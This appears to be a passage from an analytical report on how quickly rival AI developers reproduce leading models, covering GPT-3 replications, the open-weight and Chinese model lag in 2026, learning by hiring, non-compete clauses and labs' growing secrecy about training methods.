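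If methods improve g-fold a year and everyone has access to them, a developer with a tenth of the compute can match a given result after

log(10) / log(g)

years. This comes to about two years if g is 3, and one year if g is 10. Meanwhile the leaders keep buying chips. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget.

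## How long have others taken to reproduce a leading model?

If better methods reach everyone, the estimates of progress above imply that a developer with a tenth of the leaders' compute should match a given result in one to two years. In practice, a few rich companies caught up within months, while other developers never finished or ended up with a much weaker model.

Reproducing a model can mean copying its design, matching its performance or overtaking it. In 2022 the Russian bank Sber published a 13-billion-parameter model whose developers said they had reproduced the architecture of OpenAI's GPT-3. It performed about as well as a 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, far below the full 175-billion-parameter model. DeepMind's Gopher did better than GPT-3 on most tests but was not a copy of it.

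### Thirteen models like GPT-3

OpenAI described GPT-3 in a long paper in May 2020 but released neither the weights nor its training software. Ben Cottier, then at the think tank Rethink Priorities, traced other developers' work over the next two years, and his 2022 study is the most detailed history of its kind. He looked for language models of the same general type with at least 10²³ FLOP of training compute (about a third of GPT-3's) and enough data for their size, and found 13 by September 2022. The table shows eight of the models he studied, along with GPT-NeoX-20B, which fell just short of the compute threshold.

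| Model | Developer | Months from GPT-3's paper to a finished model | Cottier's judgement against GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | DeepMind | 7 | Better |
| HyperCLOVA | Naver | About 12 | Plausibly as good |
| Jurassic-1-Jumbo | AI21 Labs | About 12 | Similar |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | About 14 | Better |
| PaLM | Google | About 18 | Much better |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | EleutherAI | 20 | Worse |
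| OPT-175B | Meta | 20 | Similar |
| BLOOM | Hugging Face and partners | 26 | Similar |
| GLM-130B | Tsinghua University and Zhipu | 27 | Probably better |

Gopher's seven months is a poor guide to how fast a rival can reproduce a model from its paper, because DeepMind had begun scaling up its language models soon after Geoffrey Irving joined from OpenAI in October 2019, well before the GPT-3 paper. Irving told Cottier that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push".

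OPT-175B was the only declared replication to succeed, and Meta published it about 23 months after GPT-3. Most of that time passed before Meta began the project, which took 78 days from start to trained model, including 33 days of training. The model was ready four months before the paper came out.

Developers who waited could reproduce the model more cheaply. Cottier estimated that the final training run cost Meta $1.7 million (90% interval $1.5–2.3 million) and OpenAI $12 million ($5–33 million). The difference was mainly due to Meta's better chips. OpenAI had kept its tools secret, but within a year, in 2021, a team including Nvidia researchers published a detailed account of how to split a model across thousands of chips, together with the software, Megatron-LM. The developers of OPT-175B, Jurassic-1-Jumbo, GPT-NeoX-20B and BLOOM all used it.

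EleutherAI, a collective of independent researchers, tried to replicate GPT-3 but didn't succeed. The cloud company CoreWeave let the group use its chips for free, partly to have its hardware tested, and EleutherAI trained a 20-billion-parameter model with about 30% of GPT-3's compute. Sid Black, who did most of the work, told Cottier that a shortage of compute had held the team back more than a shortage of talent. Cottier was 65% confident that EleutherAI would have succeeded by February 2022 with enough chips.

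Like the laser builders, EleutherAI's members had practice and personal contact to draw on as well as papers. Stella Biderman, another leading contributor, said they had already trained several models with 1 to 6 billion parameters and had spent a lot of time talking to researchers at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. She also said they had probably been a bit lucky.

Hugging Face and a large group of volunteers and academics built BLOOM, and French research agencies provided computing time worth about $3.4 million. Cottier was 85% confident that all 13 models came from companies that worked on machine learning and had more than $10 million in capital, or from collaborations with such companies. He found no case of a university, a very small company or a government laboratory building such a model alone.

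The definition partly guarantees this result. At the list price for Nvidia's A100 chips and 30% utilisation, a run of 10²³ FLOP would have cost nearly $900,000, not counting experiments. Even a highly skilled group could hardly have entered the sample without a rich sponsor.

### What experience was worth in money

Cottier also estimated how far money could make up for a lack of skill. His model of a project's computing bill amounts to

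B = Q × P × K × D / U,

where Q is the compute of the final run and P is the list price of renting that compute at a chip's full speed. K is the project's total compute as a multiple of the final run, D is the fraction of the list price the developer actually pays, and U is utilisation. An experienced team wastes fewer runs, which lowers K, and keeps its chips busier, which raises U. With Q and P set for GPT-3 and A100 chips, Q × P is about $820,000. The other values below come from his worked examples, and the formula gives the bills.

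| | Leading laboratory | Small team with some experience |
|---|---|---|
| Total compute as a multiple of the final run (K) | 2 | 5 |
| Utilisation (U) | 50% | 30% |
| Fraction of list price paid (D) | 0.30 | 0.63 |
| Computing bill (B) | $1.0 million | $8.6 million |

His overall estimates were somewhat higher. A leading laboratory that had already trained a very similar model would have spent about $2 million (90% interval $0.5–5 million) to match GPT-3 by May 2022. Four people with a combined two years of full-time experience with billion-parameter models would have needed about $10 million ($3–30 million). He was 70% confident that this was roughly right. The intervals overlap, and he based his judgement of skill mostly on two projects, PaLM and GPT-NeoX-20B.

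Know-how also explains only part of the difference. In the worked examples, fewer wasted runs and better utilisation cut the bill to about a quarter, and cheaper hardware halves it again. A company gets the hardware discount by owning data centres or committing to long rentals, which takes no skill in training models.

Still, on these numbers, inexperience makes a replication several times more expensive but not impossible. This is close to MacKenzie's view of missing tacit knowledge as friction. The extra cost mattered in practice because the people with the least experience, who were mostly outside industry, were also the least likely to have $10 million.

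A scaling law published in 2022 then lowered both barriers. It predicts that a model with 15 billion parameters, trained on 1.2 trillion tokens, would reach the same loss as GPT-3 with a third of the compute. A smaller model also needs less of the specialised engineering used to split a network across many machines. The law predicts only loss, so the two models would probably differ on particular tasks.

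### Knowing what to pay attention to

Google had the money, chips and staff to build its own GPT-3 in 2020, but took about 18 months to surpass it. Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer, told Cottier that research labs like Google clearly had the resources even before OpenAI, but that it was unclear whether building such a model would have been a priority. Cottier concluded from the contrast with DeepMind that paying attention to information mattered as much as publishing it.

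The GPT-3 paper contained few new techniques. Its main lesson was that making an ordinary language model much larger improved its performance, and many readers missed this at first. The excitement came later, when people with access to the model through OpenAI's API began posting examples on Twitter of what it could do. Cottier's best guess was that knowing about GPT-3 brought forward DeepMind's and Google's own work by six months, with a 90% interval of 1 to 18 months.

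The interval is so wide that the effect could be trivial or could account for Google's entire delay. The comparison between the two companies is also a little unfair to Google, because PaLM was much more ambitious than Gopher and had about three times as many parameters as GPT-3. But the general point is plausible and easy to overlook. It is valuable to know which of many published ideas is worth spending several million dollars on, and a rival's success reveals this even if the rival publishes nothing else.

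### Working from an announcement

AlphaFold 2 is a DeepMind network that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. DeepMind showed the results at a contest in late 2020 but didn't publish a full paper until 15 July 2021. On the same day, a small academic team published its own version, RoseTTAFold.

According to Epoch AI, the academics had known the outline of DeepMind's design but not the detailed architecture, the loss functions or the training methods. In outline, the network compared the sequences of related proteins using attention, which lets it weigh how much each part of the input matters to every other part. It then built the three-dimensional shape in a module whose output rotates along with the protein.

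In seven months, the academics who built RoseTTAFold came close to AlphaFold 2 but did not match it. On a measure of how well predicted shapes fit the real ones, RoseTTAFold averaged about 80% and AlphaFold 2 about 90%. The academics clearly learned a lot from the outline, or from their own earlier work on proteins, and the ten-point gap gives a rough idea of how much the missing details added to accuracy.

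It is less clear whether they also saved compute. Epoch AI estimates that RoseTTAFold took 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP and AlphaFold 2 took 3 × 10²¹. At 30% utilisation, the RoseTTAFold estimate implies that each of the academics' 64 chips had a peak speed of about 30 trillion operations a second, but those chips can reach 125 trillion in the 16-bit mode designed for neural networks. If the team used that mode at the same utilisation, RoseTTAFold took about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, twice as much as AlphaFold 2.

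Reproducing a reasoning model took even less time. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview and said it had used reinforcement learning to train the model to reason. It also showed that scores rose with more training and with longer reasoning, but it did not publish the training method and hid most of the reasoning from users. DeepSeek released R1 four months later, with open weights and a paper describing how it had trained the model.

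*Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an analysis based on a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems, describes R1 as the first really capable open reasoning model, though one that did not fully catch up. On Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, the full version of o1, released by OpenAI in December 2024, scored 142.7. DeepSeek's improved R1 of May 2025 scored 142.2 in a slightly different edition of the index. By that measure, DeepSeek took about five months to match o1, and OpenAI had already released o1's successor by then.

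A copy that matches the original's benchmark scores may be less useful than the original. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) claims that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas newer open models can do many of the coding tasks that companies pay Anthropic for. "Nobody" is surely an exaggeration, but customers judge a model by more than its scores.

Other laboratories may have been quicker than DeepSeek. Epoch AI reports a rumour, which it considers believable, that Anthropic reimplemented reasoning within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement of o1. If the rumour is true, a few sentences of description were enough for a team that already had everything else it needed. Release dates can't show how long reproduction took, because OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, and a follower can also hold back a finished model.

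GPT-3 took the longest of the three models to replicate even though it was the best documented, which suggests that the amount of published detail did not determine how quickly others could reproduce a model. Replicating GPT-3 required an expensive training run from scratch at a time when few people thought it was worth doing. DeepSeek could add reasoning to a strong model it already had, and by then everyone in the field was watching OpenAI.

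### Attempts that fell short

These cases make replication look easier than it was, because developers who fail seldom write about it. Cottier knew of two explicit attempts to replicate GPT-3, by EleutherAI and Meta. Connor Leahy, one of EleutherAI's founders, told him of two more, Sber's model and a 6.8-billion-parameter Japanese model probably built by a single developer. Only Meta's attempt had succeeded by mid-2022. An average over successes would put the time to replicate GPT-3 at 23 months, but it would leave out the three other attempts, which might never succeed.

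Matching GPT-3's number of parameters, its best-known feature, was not enough to match its capability. Huawei, Peking University and two partners built PanGu-α within about five months of GPT-3's publication, and its largest version had 207 billion parameters, more than GPT-3. But they trained that version on only about 40 billion tokens, compared with 300 billion for GPT-3, and used about a sixth of the compute. Cottier was 90% confident that it was clearly less capable than GPT-3.

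Spending more on compute doesn't guarantee a better model either. Epoch speculatively estimates that xAI used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 4 and that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10²⁵ to train GPT-5, which came out a month later. Yet Grok 4 scored 147.4 on the Capabilities Index and GPT-5 scored 150. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking reached 145.6 four months after Grok 4 with less than a hundredth of its compute. If these estimates are even roughly right, xAI either spent heavily on training with methods that others had improved on, or was still learning how to use so many chips.

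### How far behind are open and Chinese models now?

Anyone can test open-weight models, so they can be used to measure the lag continuously. Most of the best ones are Chinese, so their lag is also a rough measure of how far behind Chinese companies are, although some of those companies keep their strongest models closed. The lag used to be much longer. In November 2022, two and a half years after the GPT-3 paper, Cottier knew of no model clearly better than GPT-3 that anyone could download immediately. GPT-4 appeared in March 2023, and *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* finds that Meta's Llama 3 405B matched it more than a year later.

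Epoch's researchers estimated that open-weight models lagged the best models of any kind by an average of four months from January to late May 2026. For each day, they took the best open-weight model available and found the latest date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. This test is lenient because an open-weight model can pass it with a lower estimated score. When they required the open-weight model to score higher, the lag grew to six months.

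A rough calculation suggests that even six months may be too low. In the same analysis, the open models are 8 points behind on average (90% interval 7–11). The frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that pace 8 points is about seven months of progress.

CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, found a still longer lag for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The model was about eight months behind the American frontier on CAISI's own set of tests, which it had fixed in advance and which included private tests, compared with about two months on the tests DeepSeek had chosen to report. DeepSeek's model came close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in mathematics, but scored 44% on a private software test on which GPT-5.5 scored 78%. CAISI is part of a government that wants to be ahead, but *How far behind are open models?* also concludes that public benchmarks understate the gap, by almost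 a factor of two. It warns, however, that outside hosting companies may run open models badly, which would make the gap on private tests look larger.

Results also depend on how one defines a match. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01) points out that developers release models in steps, so a follower's score usually falls between those of two leading models. The lag looks short if dated from the higher-scoring model and long if dated from the lower-scoring one. Fitting a smooth line through the leaders' scores is better. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) dates the lag from the first closed model to score at least as high, which partly explains why its estimate is the lowest of those below.

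Newer estimates come from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, which covers specific skills.

| Source | Data from | What it compares | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro on five subjects | About 8 |
| Epoch AI | January–May 2026 | Open models on a general index | 4, or 6 on the stricter test |
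| yaroslavvb | June 2026 | GLM-5.2 on Artificial Analysis's index | 3.4 |
| UK AISI | June 2026 | GLM-5.2 on cyberattack tasks | 4–7 |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Open models on furniture assembly from photographs | About 7 |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 on cyberattack tasks | 6–7 |
| 80,000 Hours | Late 2026 | Chinese models on dozens of tests | 6.5 |

Six to eight months is the most believable range for the lag in broad ability, with shorter lags on public tests. The lag can be very different for individual skills. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, it beat the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI in Arena's tests of front-end coding, and Axios ran the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) the next day. Within a week, UK AISI and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In their tests, K3 was given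 41 flaws in Google's browser software and never gained full control of the target, while the best American models did so in about 20 cases. K3 did complete a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, which only a few closed models had done before.

A Chinese developer had overtaken the leaders in one kind of programming but was far behind in another. On the general index, Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, and that Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven.

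### Why a steady lag is hard to interpret

The same graph supports two opposite headlines. If followers reach every level of ability seven months after the leaders, know-how or its equivalent spreads quickly, and no ability stays exclusive for long. But the leaders are also ahead on every single day. If the frontier rises by b points a year and the lag is L years, the lead is

b × L

points, for as long as both stay constant. At 14 points a year and seven months, this is about 8 points. A faster frontier widens the lead in points even if the lag in months doesn't change.

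A steady lag also doesn't show whether followers copy the leaders. Even if they copied everything, they would need time to notice what works, get it working themselves and train a model. Epoch AI uses three months as an example of the time needed for the training run alone. A seven-month lag would then leave about four months for everything else, which is very fast.

But suppose followers learn nothing from the leaders beyond the methods that the whole field shares. If the leaders have R times as much compute, shared methods become g times as efficient each year, and everyone's compute grows c-fold a year, the followers reach a given result after

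L = log(R) / log(g × c)

years. This is the earlier catch-up formula with growth in the followers' own compute added. With R = 10, c = 3 and g = 10, L comes to eight months, and with g = 3 it comes to about thirteen. The observed lag is near the fast end of this range, so followers may get some extra help, perhaps from the leaders' outputs or from using their chips more carefully. However, g is too uncertain to say so with confidence. The lag alone can't show how much hidden know-how the leaders have.

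In the formula, L stays constant only while R does, and the leaders' advantage in compute may be growing. Tang Jie, Zhipu's co-founder and chief scientist, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* says that tighter American rules on renting chips abroad have reportedly delayed Zhipu's releases, and that the lag could grow to nine months. This trade-press estimate came shortly after Artificial Analysis changed its tests in a way that hurt Chinese models. The estimate is still about the right size, because with g = 10 and c = 3, halving the followers' compute relative to the leaders' would add about two and a half months.

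## What happens to know-how when researchers change employers?

Followers who are about seven months behind have little time to rediscover what the leaders know, so hiring people who already know it is an obvious shortcut. Management researchers call this learning by hiring, which Song, Almeida and Wu define in *Learning-by-Hiring* (2003) as acquiring knowledge by recruiting experts from other firms. Some of Collins's laser builders similarly learned through people who had spent time at a laboratory with a working laser.

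The pay AI companies offer suggests that they expect researchers to bring know-how with them. In 2025 Meta reportedly offered leading researchers packages of $200 million to $500 million, as Wang, Feng and Sun (2025) note in *AI Spillover is Different*. But companies may have other reasons for paying so much. Shaolong Wu and Zefan Qian argue that large companies sometimes hire scarce researchers mainly to keep them away from rivals, according to a sceptical account of their paper by the International Center for Law & Economics, a think tank.

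### Separating knowledge from money and reputation

After a company hires a well-known researcher, its models may improve for reasons unrelated to what the researcher knows. A company that can afford the salary can usually afford more chips too, and a famous name attracts investors and other good staff. Better evidence that know-how moved with the researcher would be a specific technique that the researcher had used before and the new employer adopted after the hire, while similar companies without the researcher did not. If colleagues could still use the technique after the researcher left, the company would have kept the know-how.

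Singh and Agrawal (2011), in *Recruiting for Ideas*, studied a similar question using patents, which cite the earlier inventions they build on. They counted how often a company cited a recruit's old patents before and after the move, and compared the change with that for closely matched patents. Citations rose by about 219%. But recruits citing their own work accounted for almost half of the increase, and much of the rest came from their immediate collaborators. The recruits also remained important for longer than one might expect if colleagues were absorbing what they knew. If model training works the same way, a laboratory that hires an expert benefits mostly from that person's own work, and the knowledge spreads only slowly to everyone else.

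There seems to be no equivalent study of model training. One would be hard to do because companies don't disclose where they got techniques such as learning-rate schedules.

Song and colleagues also used patents to study engineers who moved from American to foreign firms. The hiring firm was more likely to learn from an engineer if it relied less on its own past methods and if the engineer worked outside its main specialty. By that reasoning, a new laboratory should learn more from a recruit than an established laboratory with its own methods would.

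### From universities to companies

In 2013 Google bought a start-up that Geoffrey Hinton had built out of his laboratory at the University of Toronto. Hinton joined Google along with two of his graduate students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever. The three had built the network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest, so Google in effect hired the whole winning team. Sutskever later left for OpenAI, which paid him more than $1.9 million in 2016.

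*Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) matched the publications of 42,000 AI researchers to American employment records. The share working in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019. Researchers who left academia for good wrote 65% fewer papers a year and obtained 530% more patents. The percentage increase in patents is so large because few of them had patented anything before. Their chance of patenting rose by only 6 percentage points, while their chance of publishing fell by 30. Some may have moved because they had already lost interest in publishing. Even so, the result suggests that moves into industry make know-how harder to get from papers, which gives other companies more reason to hire researchers who have it.

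Professors who join AI companies don't always leave their universities. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have let established academics keep part-time university posts, where they could continue training students. According to Fortune (2025), some professors have seen no change in how common these arrangements are, while others think they have become rarer.

Gofman and Jin (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship*, counted 211 full or partial departures of AI faculty from North American universities between 2004 and 2018. Of these faculty, 149 took jobs in industry and 62 founded start-ups. They also followed 504 former students who had founded AI companies. A one-standard-deviation increase in departures of tenured faculty was associated with nearly 5% fewer AI founders among the students who graduated four to six years later. The start-ups those students founded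 raised about 20% less early funding.

Departures one to three years before graduation had no clear effect. Gofman and Jin think this is because those students had already met the professors and learned something from them. The losses were also larger when deep learning professors left and for students with a master's or doctorate, as one would expect if the students were missing specialised knowledge.

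Gofman and Jin tested several other explanations. Departures didn't reduce the number of prestigious fellowship holders who enrolled as doctoral students, so the best students were probably not going elsewhere. Start-ups in other areas of information technology didn't suffer, which makes a general decline of the university unlikely. The effect was no stronger for founders who stayed in the university's city, so the professors' local contacts with investors don't seem to explain it. Personal recommendations might, because only students who overlapped with a famous professor could ask for one. That would produce the same timing even if later students knew just as much.

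### Half a billion job records

*Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of moves between companies. It used a database of about 535 million employment records to trace moves between listed companies in the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia from 2010 to 2022. The top tenth of recruiting companies made 73.0% of AI hires in 2022, up from 55.8% in 2010. For other kinds of work, the top tenth's share stayed near 83%, so AI hiring became more concentrated but was still less concentrated than other hiring.

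Part of the rise may simply reflect growth in the total number of AI hires. When the total is small, many companies on the list have only one or two hires, and the top tenth can't be very far ahead of them. As the total grows, larger differences between companies become possible.

Li and colleagues also estimated how much past hiring attracts new hires. In their model, a company with k earlier hires attracts new ones in proportion to

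k^α.

In the United States, α was 1.046 for AI work and 0.965 for other work, which gives large companies a slight advantage in AI hiring. A company with ten times as many earlier AI hires as another could expect about 11 times as many new ones, compared with about 9 times in other work.

The group of companies at the centre of AI hiring changed quickly. Li and colleagues scored companies with PageRank, which gives a high score to a company that recruits from others with high scores, and called the top tenth the core. In the United States, an average of 72.6% of core companies were still in the core a year later, compared with 90.5% in hiring for other work. Some of this change is probably noise, because AI workers are a tiny share of the workforce and a few recruits can move a smaller company up or down the ranking.

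These findings are hard to apply to frontier models. The data stop in 2022, when coverage of job changes began to deteriorate. Li and colleagues identify AI jobs from keywords in job titles and descriptions, and their ten most central American companies include Walmart, JPMorgan Chase and General Motors, where most AI staff do not train large language models. OpenAI and Anthropic are missing because they were not publicly traded.

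Li and colleagues measured the benefit to a company by its market value rather than the quality of its models. A one-standard-deviation rise in a company's PageRank score was associated with about 2.3% higher market value the next year, after controlling for its size and number of AI staff. The association with earnings was weaker. They acknowledge that good prospects could attract both recruits and investors, in which case the higher value would be weak evidence of a gain in knowledge.

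Wang and colleagues tried to measure the benefit more directly. They found that American listed companies sold slightly more, for a given amount of capital, materials and labour, if they had hired AI workers from companies where such workers were a larger share of the staff. Doubling that share was associated with roughly a third of one percent more sales (a coefficient of about 0.005).

Wang and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit comes from hiring from "flat" organisations, where staff experiment freely and learn a wider range of skills. This is plausible, but their measure of flatness is odd. They divide a company's number of employees by its number of management levels, up to a maximum of twelve levels. A company with 120,000 employees and twelve levels scores 10,000, and a start-up with 60 employees and three levels scores 20. The result may therefore mean that hiring from big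 companies is beneficial.

### Five cases

Individual companies can be examined more closely, but they are only rough tests. Most of the dates come from the companies' own announcements. The results in the table differ in difficulty, so the times are not a ranking.

| Case | Start | Result | Time taken | Money or chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Early 2021 | Claude 3 Opus briefly led Arena in March 2024 | About 3 years | First funding round of $124 million, with billions promised by 2023 |
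| Mistral | April 2023 | Mixtral roughly matched GPT-3.5 on Mistral's own tests in December 2023 | 8 months | First funding round of €105 million |
| xAI | March 2023 | Grok 3 led Arena in February 2025 | About 2 years | A data centre with more than 100,000 Nvidia chips |
| DeepSeek | July 2023 | R1 came close to OpenAI's o1 on some tests in January 2025 | 18 months | 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips for the final run of V3 |
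| Meta Superintelligence Labs | June 2025 | Muse Spark appeared in April 2026 | 9 months | About 1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 |

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI as a group. They included Tom Brown, lead author on the GPT-3 paper, and Jared Kaplan, lead author on the 2020 scaling laws paper. Few people had more experience with large training runs, yet they took about two years to release a model to the public. GPT-4 came out the same day and was better. Anthropic says it had a version of Claude ready in the summer of 2022 and held it back, so the release date overstates how long the work took.

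The case fits the idea that researchers take know-how with them when they change employers, but the founders also brought a reputation that helped them raise money. EleutherAI, the nearest comparison, had much less experience and far less computing power, so its failure to match GPT-3 doesn't show whether experience or computing power mattered more.

Mistral and xAI are a better comparison because they started within weeks of each other. Arthur Mensch, one of Mistral's founders, had worked on DeepMind's 2022 scaling law, and the other two founders had worked on Meta's Llama models. xAI's founding staff came from DeepMind, OpenAI, Google and elsewhere. Both companies had a respectable model within eight months, which is fast for a new organisation. xAI then bought an enormous number of chips and reached the top of the Arena leaderboard, while Mistral remained behind the leaders. Epoch AI mentions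 Mistral as a company that has recruited from OpenAI despite having much less compute. Experienced staff seem to have been enough to produce a respectable model quickly, but not to match the leading companies.

Mistral also chose to concentrate on small, cheap models, so the two companies had somewhat different goals. And if Epoch's estimates for Grok 4 are right, experience did not make xAI efficient.

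Meta is the most interesting case of learning by hiring because it already had plenty of chips and had trained Llama 3 405B before the recruits arrived. Its Llama 4 models, released in April 2025, disappointed many users. That summer, Meta put its expensive new staff in a separate laboratory under Alexandr Wang, who had run the data company Scale AI. In April 2026, Axios reported the release of Muse Spark, the first model developed under Wang. By late November, Meta's best model was close behind the leader on Arena.

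The timing suggests that the new staff helped, but Meta was also spending heavily on data centres, had bought a large stake in Scale AI, and could study everything its rivals had published in the meantime. Nobody knows how its old team would have done with the same resources. Wang and colleagues take Meta's cut of more than 600 jobs in its AI division in October 2025 as a sign that top talent alone doesn't give a company new abilities. But the cuts came less than four months after Meta set up the laboratory, which is too early to judge what the recruits had contributed.

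DeepSeek did well without recruiting many people from leading American labs. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) studied 223 researchers named on five DeepSeek papers. Nearly all had studied or trained in China, and more than half had never left the country for education or work, according to Stanford HAI, which collaborated on the study. Zegart and Johnston found that only 24% had ties to the United States and that 63% of those had spent just one year there, so fewer than one in ten had longer American experience.

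The 31 people whom Zegart and Johnston call DeepSeek's key team were experienced researchers, averaging more than 1,500 citations each. The company also grew out of a hedge fund, High-Flyer, which had already built and run a cluster of about 10,000 Nvidia chips, so DeepSeek's engineers could learn to deal with failing hardware through practice, without hiring anyone from OpenAI.

The few researchers with American experience might still have mattered out of proportion to their number. An update, *DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition* (Johnston and Zegart 2026), counts 80 researchers with some American affiliation and finds that they are the most accomplished group, averaging 4,108 citations. Johnston and Zegart write that most are now in China and have taken American methods with them. But an affiliation with an American university doesn't show that a researcher worked on a frontier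 training run, and citations measure influence on other researchers, not skill at keeping ten thousand chips busy.

The update also finds that 70.3% of the contributors who had moved between countries ended up in China. This sample can't show whether Chinese researchers generally go home, because it includes only people who worked on a Chinese company's papers. Epoch AI believes that the vast majority of Chinese researchers who go to American institutions stay.

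*Pathways to AGI* (2026) maps the people and organisations behind large language models. It puts OpenAI at the centre, as both the source and the destination of more moves than any other organisation, and traces the lineage of nearly every significant frontier model through it. OpenAI had itself recruited heavily from Google Brain, one of Google's AI laboratories. OpenAI's central position is believable, though the links on the map include investments and research collaborations as well as jobs. DeepSeek belongs to this lineage only if reading OpenAI's papers, or copying its idea of a reasoning model, counts as descent.

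All five cases are also successes of some kind, but a fair test of learning by hiring would have to include companies like Adept. Former OpenAI and Google researchers founded the start-up in 2022, and two of them had co-written the paper that introduced the Transformer. Adept never released a leading general-purpose model, and Amazon hired much of its staff in 2024.

### Does a team have to move together?

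Evidence from another profession suggests that people perform worse when they leave their colleagues behind. *Can They Take It With Them?* (Groysberg, Lee and Nanda, 2008) followed star security analysts, who study companies and advise investors. On average, the performance of those who changed employers dropped immediately and stayed lower for at least five years. The decline was sharpest among analysts who moved alone or joined a weaker firm. Those who brought colleagues with them, or joined a stronger firm, showed no significant decline.

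Analysts choose when to move and with whom, so those who moved in groups may have had better offers. *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation* (Jaravel, Petkova and Bell, 2018) avoids this problem by studying American inventors whose co-inventors died young. Eight years after the death, the surviving inventors' patents, weighted by how often others cited them, were down 15%, and their earnings were down 4%. Close-knit teams accounted for the effect. The survivors still had their own skills and jobs, so what they lost was apparently specific to working with that colleague.

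*Teams and Bankruptcy*, by Baghai, Silva and Ye, similarly found that inventors who depended on a team produced fewer and less influential patents after their employer went bankrupt. But former collaborators often moved to the same new firm, and those who did became more productive. Teams that stay together after a bankruptcy are probably the ones that worked well before it, which would exaggerate the benefit of moving together.

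Large training runs probably depend on teams even more than patents do. Five companies, for example, had to pool their data to find the storage fault on Solar Open's cluster, a problem no single recruit could have solved. A researcher who is excellent at choosing experiments may also rely on tools that colleagues built and the old employer keeps. The recruit may then look disappointing for a year or two while somebody rebuilds them.

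The AI cases don't show whether a team has to move together. Anthropic's founders moved as a group, while xAI and Meta assembled people from several employers, and all three companies built leading models or came close. Anthropic took the longest, but it started two years earlier than xAI, when less was public and investors were less eager. A company with enough money can evidently build a new team from people who haven't worked together, but no company has published how much time and compute it wasted in doing so.

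### Non-compete clauses

A non-compete clause stops employees from joining or starting a competitor for a set period after they leave. California bans such clauses. Wang and colleagues cite earlier research which found that the ban substantially increased job changes in information technology and helped Silicon Valley to form. They also cite a finding that executives who sign non-competes are only about 1.8% less likely to leave in a given year.

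Most of the leading American developers do much of their research in California. A researcher there can leave one developer and start at another within days, although trade-secret law still applies. Anthropic's founders could start a direct rival to OpenAI without first waiting a year. This freedom may be one reason the lead passes so often among the same few companies. It probably helps companies elsewhere less, because they have to persuade people to relocate.

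Wang and colleagues tested their result using differences in how strictly states enforce non-competes. Better companies may simply choose better sources of hires, but they don't control enforcement in other states. Wang and colleagues still found a benefit when they used only the variation in hiring that came from enforcement, and the pattern also held when they excluded companies based in California. But the sample still included companies elsewhere that recruit from California, which has both weak enforcement and many of the best AI workers, so the test can't fully separate the effects of the two.

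British law makes it harder to leave for a competitor. Courts there will enforce a non-compete clause if it protects a legitimate business interest and is no wider than reasonably necessary. In April 2025, Business Insider reported that Google DeepMind, based in London, was holding some of its British staff to non-competes of up to a year, on full pay. In November 2025, the British government published options for limiting or banning such clauses.

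If trailing labs are six to eight months behind the leaders, a researcher who must wait twelve months before joining one may bring secrets that it has already worked out for itself. The waiting period probably does less to protect tacit skill, because a sense of which small experiments to trust should stay useful longer than knowledge of any particular training setting. But even skilled researchers get out of practice, and they will have missed a year of new chips and the faults that come with them.

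## What do laboratories withhold, and what gets out through their models?

Much of what researchers now carry between employers is knowledge that laboratories used to publish. OpenAI's 2020 GPT-3 paper gave the model's size, number of layers and learning rate, the amount of text in each update, and the proportions of its training data. The March 2023 GPT-4 report gave none of this. OpenAI said it left out the architecture, model size, hardware, training compute, dataset and training method because of competition and the safety implications of large models.

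The GPT-4 report does describe one technical achievement. OpenAI had forecast some of GPT-4's performance from models trained with no more than a thousandth of its compute. Rivals learned that such forecasts were possible, but not how OpenAI had set up the smaller training runs.

In 2019 OpenAI withheld the largest version of GPT-2 for nine months because people might misuse it, but it published the paper at once. By 2023 it was selling access to its models and keeping its training methods secret too. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told The Verge that safety was not yet as important a reason for secrecy as competition.

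Google DeepMind later tightened its publication rules. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing seven current and former DeepMind scientists, that stricter vetting and more bureaucracy had made publishing harder (The Next Web, *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO*, 2025). *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) adds that the new rules included a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI, and that work exposing weaknesses in products had become especially hard to publish. DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing research.

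A six-month embargo lasts about as long as the lag between the leading developers and their followers. Rivals have probably had time to work out something similar by the time they can read about a method, so the embargo removes much of the paper's value to competitors while still letting the researchers publish.

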